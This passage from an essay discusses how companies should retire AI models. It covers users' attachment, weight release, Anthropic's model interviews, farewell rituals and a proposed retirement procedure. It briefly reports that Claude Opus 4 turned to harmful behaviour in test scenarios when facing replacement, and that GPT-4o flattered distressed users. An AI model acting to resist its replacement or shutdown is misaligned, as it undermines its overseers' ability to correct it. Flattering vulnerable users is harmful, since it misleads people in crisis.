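There are good arguments against a general duty to keep retired models available. Saver and Saver worry that if makers had to support every experimental implant, they would be reluctant to develop new ones or switch to better designs. AI companies might react similarly, perhaps by giving assistants less personality so that nobody would miss them. Paid access is also unfair to people who can't afford it, who may include some of the loneliest users.

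Releasing the weights would let people use the model without depending on the company. Anyone with suitable hardware could run it, and enthusiasts would no doubt host it for everyone else. But the company could not undo the release. If the model had flattered people during a breakdown, it would go on doing so, and nobody could correct every copy. That seems a decisive objection to releasing GPT-4o, given the reported reasons for its withdrawal. The case for release is much stronger when a small companion app with no such record is about to close and its users would otherwise lose their companions.

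### Concern for the model itself

Some people object to retirement for the model's sake. Anthropic says one of its reasons for preserving weights, and the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. It also cites safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when it faced replacement and had no other way to object.

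Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave largely neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a trial version of a support page for those users. Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company accepts that the context of the interview can bias a model's answers, and it does not promise to act on them.

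This concern is separate from concern for users, and the two can call for different measures. If a model has interests, they would matter even if nobody had used it for a year. Storing the weights might serve those interests without helping Carol. She might take comfort in having Edmund rebuilt on a newer model, even if that did nothing for the old one.

### Do designed endings help?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer the most detailed proposals for ending a relationship with an AI companion. They gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to be about an ending, and read about 800 closely.

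People who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One had saved a companion's letters and conversations and kept loading them into new systems, where she would "glitch, and die again". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended it themselves seemed to find closure most easily. One of them set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character.

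The people who chose to leave were probably readier to do so, and they were a small part of the sample, so this does not show that choosing an ending causes closure. But the finding about reversibility is a warning for companies. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day in August 2025, it showed users that protest could reverse a retirement, which gave them good reason to try again in February. Anthropic has said it hopes to make past models available again, which could have a similar effect on people waiting for one.

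The paper's designs show the companion as a cloud so that users expect from the start that it won't last. After a user does something like contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests it may be time to finish. The companion says goodbye, users share a ritual, and the app reviews what each person has achieved with other people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer these screens as illustrations for designers to discuss and do not report testing whether they help.

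Such rituals would suit an app that sets out to teach social skills. But when a company retires a general assistant, Carol loses Edmund because of the company's budget, not because she has completed anything, so congratulating her on her progress could seem insulting. The ritual also implies that the companion was not real, which some users would find cruel at that moment.

Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. This is sensible, but people mourn a companion they consider gone and move one they consider still there. A company cannot know which option a given user needs, so it should offer both without pushing either.

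The evidence for each measure is thin:

- No one seems to have tested a farewell ritual for a retired model. The nearest evidence, from the warnings in the Moxie robot study and the goodbyes in the British trial, is encouraging but indirect.
- Exports had mixed results for the Chinese users who rebuilt their companions.
- GPT-4o ran alongside its successors for six months after its return, and OpenAI says that nearly all use moved to GPT-5.2. Since most people had no access to the old model, this says little about whether they were content to switch. Nor did the overlap prevent an outcry when it ended.

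### A procedure for retirement

The company should first find out who depends on the model and how. Usage records show how often people use it but not what it means to them, so the company should survey a random sample of users, including people who use it only once or twice a week. A sample can't reliably predict the number of emergencies, because they are too rare. In the example above, a survey of 2,000 people would include about 600 with an interpersonal attachment, of whom perhaps three would need urgent help. The company should plan for several times as many emergencies as its best estimate.

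The notice each group needs depends on what they have to do before the model goes.

| Bond | Minimum notice | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | Two months | Trying the replacement on real work and rewriting instructions |
| Incorporation | Three months | Learning to use the new version, with the old one to fall back on |
| Interpersonal attachment | Two to three months | Saving conversations, deciding whether to move the persona, saying goodbye |

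Nobody has tested these periods. Anthropic already gives developers two months, and the three-month figure is a guess based on how long people with new cochlear implants keep returning for adjustments. Because a company cannot reliably tell which users belong in which row, everyone should get three months. A much longer period might be worse for people like Carol, who could spend all of it dreading the date.

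The announcement should give the real reason for the retirement and a fixed date. The company should send it by email as well as in the app, since some users, like Zhan Wei in China, will not open the app for days. The company should also choose the date with care, as GPT-4o's last day in ChatGPT was the day before Valentine's Day.

Wu cites research recommending that software developers mark a feature as deprecated, and tell people what to use instead, before they remove it. This convention would also help users of an assistant, and would mean running both versions side by side for the full three months. Hamid could write to his sister with the new version and go back to the old one for a letter to his bank. Companies already know how to do this, because OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes such a transition period for organisations.

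Users will ask the old model about its retirement, and the company should decide in advance how the model will answer. The model should confirm the date and let users talk about the retirement. It must not beg to be saved or suggest that the user could have prevented the retirement, for the same reason that a companion AI should not plead with a user who says goodnight.

Users need to be able to export their assistant's memory, including their persona instructions, in a form that other services can use. The company should test this by importing some of the exported files into another service. It should also tell users that a rebuilt companion may feel different, and keep the export available for at least six months after the retirement, because some people will not be able to face using it at first.

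Crisis support should begin with the announcement and continue for some weeks after the model's last day. It needs human staff, because offering only the new model as a counsellor would send grieving people to the model that replaced the one they lost. Counsellors should know what the old model meant to its users, so that they don't begin by explaining that it was only software.

If the company is retiring the model because it is dangerous, three months is too long to leave it unchanged. The company could immediately withdraw the model from children and send conversations about suicide to a safer one, and tell users it is doing so. If the danger is confined to those conversations, everyone else can still have the full notice. Otherwise, the company should withdraw the model at once and put the effort it would have spent on an overlap into supporting users.

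The company should contact a sample of users a week, a month and six months after it retires a model. It should ask whether they can do their work, how much they miss the model and whether they are seeing other people more or less than before. People who have cancelled their accounts are the easiest to lose track of and may be the most upset, so before retiring the model, the company should ask users for permission to contact them afterwards.

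The company could also use the retirement to test whether a farewell helps users. Suppose it gives 10,000 users the same notice, exports and support, but offers a designed farewell to only 5,000 of them, chosen at random. If 30% of the users offered the farewell and 36% of the others still miss the model badly after a month, the farewell probably helped. If the percentages are the same, the next company to retire a model can spend the money on counsellors instead.
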